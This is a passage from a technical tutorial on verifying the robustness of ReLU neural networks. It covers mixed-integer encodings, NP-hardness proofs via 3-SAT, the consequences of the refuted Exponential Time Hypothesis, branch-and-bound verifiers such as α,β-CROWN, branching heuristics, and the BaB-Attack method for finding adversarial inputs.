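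Computing good bounds also takes time. Interval arithmetic is fast. It adds up the lowest and the highest possible contributions of the incoming values, even though these extremes may not occur together. Solving a linear program for each bound is slower but gives tighter bounds. Tjeng and colleagues run interval arithmetic first, then solve linear programs only for ReLUs whose state is still undecided, a method they call progressive tightening. They stop once l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, because a tighter bound wouldn't improve the encoding.

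They also left out one part of their method at a time to measure how much each contributed. The task was to decide whether a small convolutional network, trained to be robust, was robust on each MNIST test image at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞. The times are means per image.

| Left out | Computing bounds (s) | Solving (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
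| Bounds specific to the ball | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
| Asymmetric bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 |

Without bounds specific to the ball, the solver used bounds that hold for every valid image, as in the ε = 0.3 example. The 57.96 seconds exclude the one-time 3,593 seconds spent computing those bounds. Leaving out asymmetric bounds meant replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. A ReLU whose input runs from −0.1 to 5 then gets the bounds −5 and 5. Three of the four earlier mixed-integer verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss used symmetric bounds like these.

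When the time rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds, about 97% of the longer time went on computing bounds. This is probably because the linear programs for later layers contain the encoding of the earlier ones, so a weak encoding already slows the bound computation. Solving the final program also slowed, from 0.08 to 133 seconds, and 3% of the images ran out of time.

The ablation also helps to explain why two early comparisons had opposite results. Katz and colleagues found that Gurobi did badly against Reluplex, but Tjeng and colleagues found their mixed-integer verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding minimum adversarial distances on MNIST. The networks and tasks differed, but much of the change probably came from the bounds rather than an inherent advantage of one kind of solver. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition,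 still applies the encoding to smaller networks, with bounds from a faster method.

### NP-completeness and the 3-SAT construction

Good bounds help on many queries, but the general problem remains NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and that every other problem with such certificates can be translated into this one in polynomial time.

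In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) use the activation pattern as the certificate for membership in NP. The pattern takes one bit per ReLU, and once it is fixed, a linear program finds a suitable input or shows that the pattern has none. Katz and colleagues had used the adversarial input itself as the certificate, but Sälzer and Lange noticed a gap in that proof. The input's coordinates are real numbers, and the proof did not show that a short list of digits is enough to write them down. Using activation patterns also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

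The other half of the proof is a translation of 3-SAT, a problem already known to be hard. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

The translation gives the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. Each clause becomes one ReLU. For the clause "A or B or not C" it computes

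max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The clause's ReLU outputs 1 when a = b = 0 and c = 1, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other seven. If all the clause ReLUs output 0, the assignment satisfies the formula.

Fractional inputs could cheat, however. Take a formula that requires "A or A or A" and also "not A or not A or not A". No assignment satisfies both, but at a = 0.5 both clause ReLUs output 0. The network therefore needs two more ReLUs for each variable x, which together compute

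max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½).

Between 0 and 1, this sum equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to equal ½ for every variable rules out fractional inputs.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the verification competition uses this kind of construction. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. One output must be at least 1, which means the formula is true, and the other must be at most 0, which means the inputs are whole numbers. The benchmark contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables. Because the answers are known in advance, the benchmark can expose bugs in verifiers.

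A different translation turns the formula into an ordinary robustness query. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) uses four ReLUs per clause and no separate condition on the inputs. The network's highest output for inputs between 0 and 1 is one third of the maximum number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. For a formula with k clauses, we can use the network's output as the score of the wrong class and give the true class a constant score of (k − ½)/3. The point with every coordinate at ½ is then classified correctly, and the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around it contains an adversarial input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

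Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. In networks with more layers, it stays NP-hard even when the weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

Soltanalian tested whether this hardness depends on perfectly tuned weights by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 to every weight and constant. For a formula with k clauses from a hard family, the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−k/8). So no sound and complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time on the noisy versions of every network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The theorem concerns worst-case networks and does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

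Proving a ball safe is the complementary problem. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that it is coNP-hard even for networks with two layers. Some safe balls therefore probably have no short certificate, whereas an adversarial input always has one, its activation pattern.

### What the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness alone does not establish how slow the search must be. For sharper results, many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which conjectured that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn), even allowing an extra factor polynomial in the length of the formula. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published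 lower bounds had assumed ETH.

At least one of them concerns ReLU verification. A network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n ReLUs per hidden layer divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. For the two-input example, this gives 2² = 4, the four regions in the table above. An algorithm can visit every region and solve a linear program in each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that this brute-force method is essentially optimal if ETH holds, in the sense that for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d. That conclusion is now unsupported, but it hasn't been shown false, because refuting ETH does not by itself supply a faster algorithm.

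Froese and colleagues' other results rest on different assumptions. They proved that, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, no algorithm has a running time of some function of d, however large, times a fixed polynomial in the size of the network. Such an algorithm might be practical for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, and the refutation of ETH does not imply that they are equal.

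| Result on ReLU networks | Assumption needed | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an adversarial input exists is NP-complete (Katz and colleagues, repaired by Sälzer and Lange) | none | stands |
| Proving safety is coNP-hard with two layers | none | stands |
| Random noise in the weights does not make every query easy (Soltanalian) | randomized algorithms cannot solve all NP problems efficiently | stands |
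| No running time of the form f(d) times a fixed polynomial (Froese and colleagues) | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
| Visiting every region is essentially optimal (Froese and colleagues) | ETH | support lost |

A weaker version of the lost bound may be recoverable. Brunner and colleagues propose relying on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which they prove equivalent to a weak form of ETH. This form rules out only algorithms that solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for some constant δ > 0. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) instead assumes that FPT ≠ W[1].

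The new 3-SAT algorithms do not yet help verifiers. They run in less than exponential time, but still not in polynomial time. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no gain on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

Faster 3-SAT algorithms also do not automatically speed up every NP-complete problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the gain carries over only to problems that can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. For several graph problems, the natural translation uses on the order of n log n variables, which is too many. ReLU verification probably faces a similar obstacle, because a Boolean formula would have to represent the network's arithmetic bit by bit.

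## Proving regions safe by branch and bound

The leading verifiers of 2026 rarely hand a whole query to a general mixed-integer solver. They use branch and bound, which splits the ball into regions and tries to prove each one safe:

1. Take a region from the list of open regions. At the start, the list contains only the whole ball.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin, a number that the margin can't fall below anywhere in the region. If it is positive, the region is safe and the verifier discards it.
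3. Otherwise, run the real network on a promising point, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is negative, the point is an adversarial input and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, split the region in two and add both parts to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the whole ball is safe. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are versions of branch and bound that differ in how they compute bounds, how they split regions, and which region they take next. Most progress since then has come from better bounds and splits.

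### Bounding the margin

Interval arithmetic gives the bound that takes the least computation. In the two-input network at ε = 0.4, both z1 and z2 range from −0.8 to 0.8, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.8. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is too low to show whether the region is safe. The true minimum is 0.2. The interval bound is lower because it assumes both ReLUs can output 0.8 at once, although z1 reaches 0.8 only at (0.4, 0.4) and z2 only at (0.4, −0.4).

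A better bound has to keep track of how each ReLU depends on the input. The standard tool is the triangle relaxation. If the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With z on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU between l and u forms the two lower sides, and the triangle is the smallest convex set containing that graph. Allowing the binary variable in the mixed-integer encoding to be fractional gives the same triangle.

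A linear-programming solver can minimize the margin over all the triangles at once, but it is slow. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues needed more than two seconds for each linear program, so a search could solve fewer than 1,800 in an hour.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, replaced the solver with substitution. Their method, CROWN, works backwards from the margin:

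1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs y.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU's output with a linear function of its input z. If y has a negative coefficient, a large y lowers the margin, so use the upper side of the triangle. If the coefficient is positive, use a line below the ReLU, y ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum that defines it, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
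4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin in the ball. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x⁰ is a·x⁰ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), so no solver is necessary. The method first needs the bounds l and u for every ReLU, which can come from applying the same procedure to each z, one layer at a time.

In the example, the upper side of each triangle is y ≤ 0.5z + 0.4. Both ReLUs have coefficient −1 in the margin, so

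m ≥ 1 − (0.5·z1 + 0.4) − (0.5·z2 + 0.4) = 0.2 − x1.

The last step uses z1 + z2 = 2·x1. Since x1 can be as large as 0.4, the bound is −0.2, which is better than −0.6 but still doesn't decide the query. For any positive ε, the interval bound is 1 − 4ε, the linear bound is 1 − 3ε, and the true minimum is 1 − 2ε, so both bounds fall further below the true minimum as the ball grows.

CROWN is fast enough for much larger networks. Zhang and colleagues bounded the minimum adversarial distance for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The same substitution works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, as long as one line bounds the curve from above and another bounds it from below.

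### Optimizing the slopes

Any slope α from 0 to 1 in the lower line gives a valid bound. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always set α to the slope of the upper line. CROWN sets α separately for each ReLU, which raised the certified lower bounds by up to 26% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The choice can matter a lot, even for a single ReLU. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on ReLU(z) − z/4 for z between −0.8 and 0.8. The true minimum is 0.

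| Slope α | Lower bound on ReLU(z) − z/4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/2 (the slope of the upper line) | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.6 |

The best slope depends on the rest of the expression, so no fixed rule always finds it. *Fast and Complete* (2020) instead improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. The verifier can stop after a few steps because every intermediate set of slopes gives a valid bound.

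Adjusting the slopes cannot tighten the bound in the running example, though. Both ReLUs have negative coefficients in the margin, so CROWN uses only the upper sides of the triangles, which l and u determine.

### A proof with five nodes

At ε = 0.4 the verifier therefore has to split the problem into cases. It starts with z1 and treats z1 ≤ 0 and z1 ≥ 0 separately. ReLU(z1) is exactly 0 in the first case and exactly z1 in the second, so neither case needs a triangle relaxation for ReLU(z1).

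| Node | Region | Linear lower bound on m | Lowest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole square | 0.2 − x1 | −0.2 | split on z1 |
| 2 | z1 ≤ 0 | 0.6 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.2 | safe |
| 3 | z1 ≥ 0 | 0.6 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.2 | split on z2 |
| 4 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 0.2 | safe |
| 5 | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 1 − 2·x1 | 0.2 | safe |

In node 3 the bound is lowest at (0.4, 0.4). The real margin there is 0.2, so the point is a spurious counterexample and the search continues. Splitting on z2 gives nodes 4 and 5, which contain no unstable ReLUs, so their bounds are exact. Nodes 2, 4 and 5 cover the square, so no input in it is adversarial.

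A full tree for two ReLUs has seven nodes. The proof needed only five because node 2 was safe without a decision about z2. Savings like this make the method practical on real networks.

The overall bound is the lowest bound among the regions that together cover the ball. Here it stays at −0.2 until the final split, even though half the square has been proved safe by then. If a verifier runs out of time, the overall bound it has reached is still valid and may be useful even when negative.

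### Split constraints and GPUs

No node's bound in that proof would have changed if CROWN had minimized its linear function over the whole square instead of the node's region. Usually, though, ignoring the node's region gives looser bounds. Suppose a deeper version of the network had another ReLU with input z3 = x1. In node 5, z1 and z2 are both at least 0, so x1 = (z1 + z2)/2 is also at least 0, and the new ReLU is never off. But minimizing x1 over the whole square gives −0.4, which makes the ReLU look unstable.

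A linear-programming solver can simply add z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 to its constraints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to do the same inside the substitution. For each split z ≥ 0, they subtract βz from the function they want to bound, where β is a multiplier of at least 0. For z ≤ 0, they add βz. Within the region, either change can only lower the function, so a lower bound on the new function is also one on the original. With β = 1/2 for both splits, the bound on z3 becomes

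x1 − ½(x1 + x2) − ½(x1 − x2) = 0.

The new ReLU is therefore stable. β-CROWN improves the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Any multipliers of at least 0 give a sound bound, so this ascent too can stop at any step.

The multipliers also help with empty regions, where the splits contradict each other and no input satisfies them all. A verifier that ignores the split constraints may keep splitting such a region needlessly. Wang and colleagues point out that it can split every ReLU and still fail to rule the region out, so the search is incomplete unless it runs a separate check. With multipliers, the bound on many of these regions rises above zero, and the verifier can discard them.

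Substitution is so useful because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many regions at once. Linear-programming solvers mostly run on ordinary processors and are hard to parallelize in this way. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how β-CROWN bounds thousands of regions in one batch instead of solving a linear program for each. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, puts the number at tens of thousands.

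On a standard set of CIFAR-10 queries, Wang and colleagues' method was up to about 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver. Most tools now use GPUs in some way. According to Ladner and colleagues, 10 of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition ran on a machine with a GPU.

### What single-neuron relaxations cannot prove

For the example at ε = 0.4, no relaxation that treats each ReLU separately is tight enough to make splitting unnecessary. The bounds l = −0.8 and u = 0.8 are exact, and the triangle is the smallest convex set around each ReLU, but solving the resulting linear program exactly still gives −0.2.

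*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* shows that the same limit applies to a large family of methods, including interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin and CROWN. None of them can give a better bound than the linear program with the tightest possible l and u for every ReLU. The paper also proves that attaching multipliers to the original problem, without relaxing the ReLUs first, gives exactly the same best bound, although this approach had seemed to avoid the limit.

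The limit matters most if existing methods are already close to it. To check, the paper solved the best relaxation exactly for a range of networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One experiment bounded the robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies or for which an adversarial input exists in the ball. The networks in this experiment were small ones for MNIST, with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each.

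| Training | ε | Robust error is at least (PGD) | At most (mixed-integer) | At most (best relaxation) | At most (fast relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial inputs | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first two networks, the enormous extra computation improved on the fast relaxation by about ten percentage points but left most of the gap. The mixed-integer verifier did better within an hour per image because it could split. The third network had been trained to have a good relaxed bound, and even the fast relaxation came within four points of the exact answer, 14.45%. So the barrier is serious for some networks but minor for others.

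### Constraints on several ReLUs at once

Besides splitting, a verifier can get past the barrier by adding constraints that link several ReLUs. In the example, the triangles allow y1 + y2 to reach 1.2, but in the real network the sum never exceeds 0.8. With the constraint y1 + y2 ≤ 0.8, the verifier would get m ≥ 0.2 at the root and wouldn't need to split.

This is a multi-neuron relaxation. The difficulty is finding such constraints without much computation. One way is to choose the left-hand side, here y1 + y2, and bound it for each combination of the two neurons being on or off. The maxima in the four cases are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so y1 + y2 ≤ 0.8 holds everywhere. This is a small branch and bound of its own, but the verifier can reuse the resulting constraint in every later region.

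In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) have 3^d − 2d − 1 combinations to bound for a group of d ReLUs, which is 4 for two ReLUs, 20 for three and 72 for four. Because this number grows quickly, they select only two or three ReLUs from one layer at a time. They choose these by adapting a rule that other verifiers use to decide where to split, reasoning that both tasks call for ReLUs with a poor relaxation. They compute the extra constraints only once, before the first split.

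Shmuel and Katz built this into Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, and tested it on 344 robustness queries about fully connected MNIST classifiers, with a time limit of 235 minutes per query.

| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Mean time per solved query (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron only | 202 | 751 |
| Multi-neuron for a few selected ReLUs | 301 | 619 |
| Multi-neuron for nearly all | 94 | 4,622 |

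Adding multi-neuron constraints nearly everywhere usually takes too much computation, but on one network that included multiplication and softmax, it solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the selective method and 10 for single-neuron bounds. None of the six networks was a plain ReLU network, and most used a variant, leaky ReLU. Marabou runs on CPUs, and the gain may be smaller for a GPU verifier, which can make up for weaker bounds by checking far more regions.

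Cutting planes are a related idea from integer programming. A cutting plane is an inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any real solution the search still needs. α,β-CROWN uses two methods of this kind, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. GCP-CROWN gives each cut its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. BICCOS derives cuts from regions that the search has already closed. For example, suppose a region with ReLU 5 on and ReLU 9 off turned out to be safe. With a5 and a9 as the binary variables from the mixed-integer encoding, the cut is

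a5 + (1 − a9) ≤ 1,

which rules out that combination everywhere else in the tree. Otherwise the search might meet it again in many other branches and have to prove it safe each time.

### Splitting the inputs or the ReLUs

A verifier can also split the input region, for example by halving the range of x1. This narrows the inputs to every layer, so all the bounds l and u can tighten, whereas splitting on a ReLU may not tighten the bounds in earlier layers. Splitting the input also never creates contradictory regions, because each half is a nonempty box.

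In the example, cutting at x1 = 0 gives a bound of 0.47 on the left half, which proves it safe, and −0.07 on the right. Cutting the right half again at x1 = 0.2 gives bounds of 0.28 and 0.04, so this proof also takes five nodes. Cutting at x2 = 0 first would have been worse, because the bound would have been −0.07 on both halves.

To choose which input to cut, Bunel and colleagues estimate the bounds on both halves for each input and pick the input whose worse half has the highest bound. In this example x1 and x2 tie, because the worse half has a bound of −0.07 either way. They mention using the better half's bound or the product of the two bounds instead, and the better half's bound would correctly favor x1.

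Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, Bunel and colleagues' version solved 98.40% of 188 properties with a one-hour limit, while Reluplex solved 79.26% in two hours. Much of the gain came from choosing the cut well and keeping the bounds up to date, and Reluplex also used a slower linear-programming solver. Input splitting itself was not the main reason, since a simpler version that always cut the longest side did only slightly better than one that split ReLUs and recomputed all the bounds after each split.

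Splitting inputs becomes impractical when a network has hundreds of them. Halving the range of one pixel out of 784 barely changes the bounds, and halving all of them would produce 2^784 boxes. A single ReLU in a later layer can depend on many pixels, so splitting on it can tighten the bounds much more. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, as Ladner and colleagues report. CORA, another tool in the competition, splits both at the same time.

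### Choosing the next split

A large network may have thousands of unstable ReLUs, and a bad choice near the root is expensive because both halves inherit the wasted split. Bunel and colleagues' rule for ReLUs, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Leaving out a term for the constants in the network, the score of a ReLU that counts against the margin is

|coefficient| × u·(−l)/(u − l).

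The fraction is the height of the triangle's upper side at z = 0, where the relaxation is furthest from the real ReLU. One backward pass scores every ReLU, so the rule takes very little compute. In the example, z1 and z2 both score 0.4.

Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) checks these estimates by computing actual bounds. It takes the few ReLUs with the best scores, computes bounds for both halves of each split, and chooses the ReLU that gives the largest improvement. This takes more computation per split but usually requires fewer splits, and α,β-CROWN uses FSB as its standard rule.

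*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two levels. For each candidate, the method tries the split, splits each half again, and scores the result. It does this only near the top of the tree, where a good choice saves the most work, and then returns to a rule that needs less computation.

In Marabou, a split that makes m other ReLUs stable in one half and n in the other scores mn/(m + n + 1). Stabilizing five in each half scores about 2.3, while stabilizing nine in one and one in the other scores only about 0.8, because the half with one stabilized ReLU would remain nearly as hard as before. The trial splits can also establish facts about the whole region. If a ReLU is on in both halves, it is on everywhere in the region, and the verifier keeps that result even if it chooses a different split.

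The headline gain of up to 57% more solved instances comes from one benchmark, NAP, where lookahead raised the number that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47 out of 235. With other lookahead settings, it solved between 36 and 47. Over all six Marabou benchmarks, the total with BaBSR rose from 1,192 to 1,228 out of 2,355, a 3% increase. With Marabou's own splitting rule, the total rose from 1,174 to 1,201.

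Lookahead in α,β-CROWN, where FSB already looks one level ahead, solved only two more instances, but it gave average speedups of 15% to 24% on the safe instances that needed branching. Lookahead helps mainly on hard queries. In Marabou, it cut the time for one hard query from 538 seconds to 66 but raised the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) use the spurious counterexample to choose which ReLU to split. The linear bound has its minimum at a corner of the ball, which can be found from the signs of the bound's coefficients. At that corner, they measure how far each triangle's upper side lies above the real ReLU and multiply this gap by the size of the ReLU's coefficient. They split the ReLU with the highest product because it contributed most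 to the spurious counterexample.

For the running example, the bound at the root is 0.2 − x1, which is lowest along the whole edge x1 = 0.4. Li and colleagues' formula gives the corner (0.4, −0.4) on that edge. At this corner z1 = 0 and z2 = 0.8, so the upper side of the relaxation lies 0.4 above the first ReLU but touches the second. The rule therefore splits on z1, whereas BaBSR scores the two ReLUs equally.

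They count only errors from the upper side, because α-CROWN can already adjust the lower line by changing its slope. On one CIFAR-10 network, including the lower side raised the average number of regions from 578 to 43,855 on the queries that both versions solved. Using the real network's gradient instead of the bound's coefficients was also much worse, probably because a ReLU that is off at the chosen point has a zero gradient and is therefore ignored.

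Li and colleagues compared their rule with BaBSR and FSB inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the mean time in seconds in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues' rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.80) | 8 (7.07) | 6 (10.27) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.18) | 52,884 (30.90) | 19,768 (19.61) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.66) | 48,757 (29.37) | 34,936 (26.11) |
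| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.53) | 996 (9.64) | 651 (8.40) |

A few hard queries account for nearly all of the drop from 1,699 to 8, since the median for BaBSR on that network was one branch. On the Wide network, the new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of queries, but its mean was worse because it did very badly on a few. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the lowest mean time on three, although the new rule had a lower median time than FSB on all four. The new rule is therefore the better choice for a typical query, while the extra checking in FSB seems to protect against the rare query where a bad early split leads to an enormous tree.

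## Steering the search towards an adversarial input

If a ball contains an adversarial input, branch and bound will eventually find one, but verifiers build trees that are poorly suited to finding it quickly. To prove a ball safe, a verifier has to raise every region's bound above zero, so it usually splits the region with the worst bound first. Both halves tend to have better bounds than their parent, so the search moves to another region that now has the worst bound. This makes the tree wide and shallow. A tree that has grown evenly to a million regions is only about 20 splits deep, while a network may have hundreds of unstable ReLUs.

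Adversarial inputs lie much deeper in the search tree. Each one belongs to an activation pattern, which is a leaf of the full tree, where no unstable ReLUs are left. Higher in the tree, a negative bound may only reflect a loose relaxation. The verifier can never discard a region that contains an adversarial input, but it may not return to that region for a long time.

### Testing the point where the relaxation is lowest

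The simplest remedy is to run the real network on the point where the relaxation is lowest. In the two-input example, the linear bound for the whole square is

m ≥ 1 − 2ε − x1,

which is lowest at x1 = ε, for instance at (ε, 0).

| ε | Linear bound | Lowest value | True margin at (ε, 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 − x1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | spurious counterexample |
| 0.6 | −0.2 − x1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | adversarial input |

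At ε = 0.6, running the network once answers the query before any split. PGD needed eight steps when started from (−0.3, 0.5) and never moved from (−0.4, 0.1), where the network's gradient is zero. The linear bound slopes towards x1 = ε even at that point, because it must hold across the whole square, including where the ReLUs are active.

Li and colleagues compare three ways of getting such a point. A linear-programming solver finds the exact minimum of the relaxation but is too slow for a verifier that bounds thousands of regions at once. PGD is much faster, but a failed run gives no point that violates even the relaxation, so it can't guide the next split. They therefore construct the point from the signs of the bound's coefficients. The verifier has already computed these coefficients, so this method takes almost no extra work.

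This rule always returns a corner of the ball, so on its own it can't find adversarial inputs in the interior. Verifiers therefore also try other candidates. For example, α,β-CROWN runs PGD from points that its bounding step produces. Once a region has no unstable ReLUs left, a linear program can find the lowest margin there exactly.

### BaB-Attack

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, a redesigned search that looks for an activation pattern containing an adversarial input. A general-purpose mixed-integer solver can search the same patterns, but it makes no use of the network's structure, doesn't start from the results of gradient-based attacks, and hardly uses GPUs.

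BaB-Attack runs two searches in parallel, one downwards from the root of the tree and one outwards from individual leaves. Both use a shared pool of inputs in the ball that the network classifies correctly but with a small margin. A version of PGD with deliberately varied starting points fills the pool at the beginning. Later, both searches add the best points they find, and BaB-Attack keeps those with the smallest margins and distinct activation patterns.

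The downward search is a beam search, which follows a limited number of branches and drops the others:

1. Split the current region on D ReLUs at once, which gives 2^D smaller regions.
2. Bound all of them in one batch on the GPU, and discard those with a positive bound.
3. Pick K of the remaining regions at random, favoring those with low bounds.
4. Repeat from these K regions, so that each round goes D levels deeper.

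In step 3, the chance of picking a region with bound b is proportional to e^(−Tb), where T is 0.1 by default. A region whose bound is 10 lower is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The experiments used D = 8, so each region produced 256 new regions per round. In the two-input network at ε = 0.6, one round with D = 2 would reach all four activation patterns. It would discard the pattern with both ReLUs off and keep the other three, each of which contains adversarial inputs.

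On a real network, BaB-Attack can stop the beam search before it reaches a leaf and pass the most promising regions to a mixed-integer solver, along with the ReLU states already chosen. This leaves a much smaller program than the original query. Each program had a time limit of 30 to 360 seconds, depending on the network.

Diving makes the programs smaller still by fixing every ReLU on which the near-misses agree. Suppose the pool contains three near-misses for a network with four unstable ReLUs:

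| Near-miss | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | off | on | on |
| B | on | off | off | on |
| C | on | off | on | off |

Diving would fix ReLU 1 as on and ReLU 2 as off, which leaves 4 patterns to search instead of 16. The reasoning is that an adversarial input probably shares the states common to all the near-misses. If that guess is wrong, the solver searches a region that contains no adversarial input. A threshold sets how many near-misses in the pool must share a state before diving fixes it, and in the experiments all of them had to.

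The other search starts from a near-miss and explores similar activation patterns. It keeps most ReLUs in the near-miss's state, frees those whose states differ across the pool, and uses the solver to find the lowest margin. Starting from near-miss A, it would free ReLUs 3 and 4. In this example that gives the same four patterns as diving, but diving must also keep to the splits that the beam search has made. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had tried running PGD again from the near-misses, but it didn't help because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimized them.

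BaB-Attack gives up completeness for speed. Its beam search drops regions with negative bounds, even though they have not been proved safe. Returning to them later would make the search complete, but would usually take too much time and memory. As with PGD, failing to find an adversarial input therefore does not prove that none exists.

### What BaB-Attack found

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the method on images that other attacks could not break and a verifier could not prove robust. To find these hard instances, they ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, then AutoAttack, and finally the verifier α,β-CROWN. They used all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ ball.

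Two of the eight networks were trained to make proofs easier, and together they left only one hard instance, compared with 3,200 for the other six. BaB-Attack and a mixed-integer solver each had up to an hour per instance on eight processor cores, and BaB-Attack also used a GPU. The solver received tight bounds from α-CROWN, which made it a stronger competitor than the original mixed-integer verifier. The times are averages over successful runs.

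| Network | ε | Hard instances | Broken by the solver | Time (s) | Broken by BaB-Attack | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 66 | 20 | 36 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 20 | 2,210 | 32 | 167 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 989 | 3 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 867 | 1 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 3 | 1,852 | 6 | 108 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 | 938 | 26 | 66 |
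| Total | | 3,200 | 56 | | 88 | |

BaB-Attack's 88 successes are on images where at least 1,000 PGD runs per image had found nothing, but they make up less than 3% of the hard instances. The other 3,112 stayed undecided, and these figures don't show how many of them are safe. BaB-Attack broke 43% of the hard instances on network A, the smallest, and about 2% on the other five networks combined.

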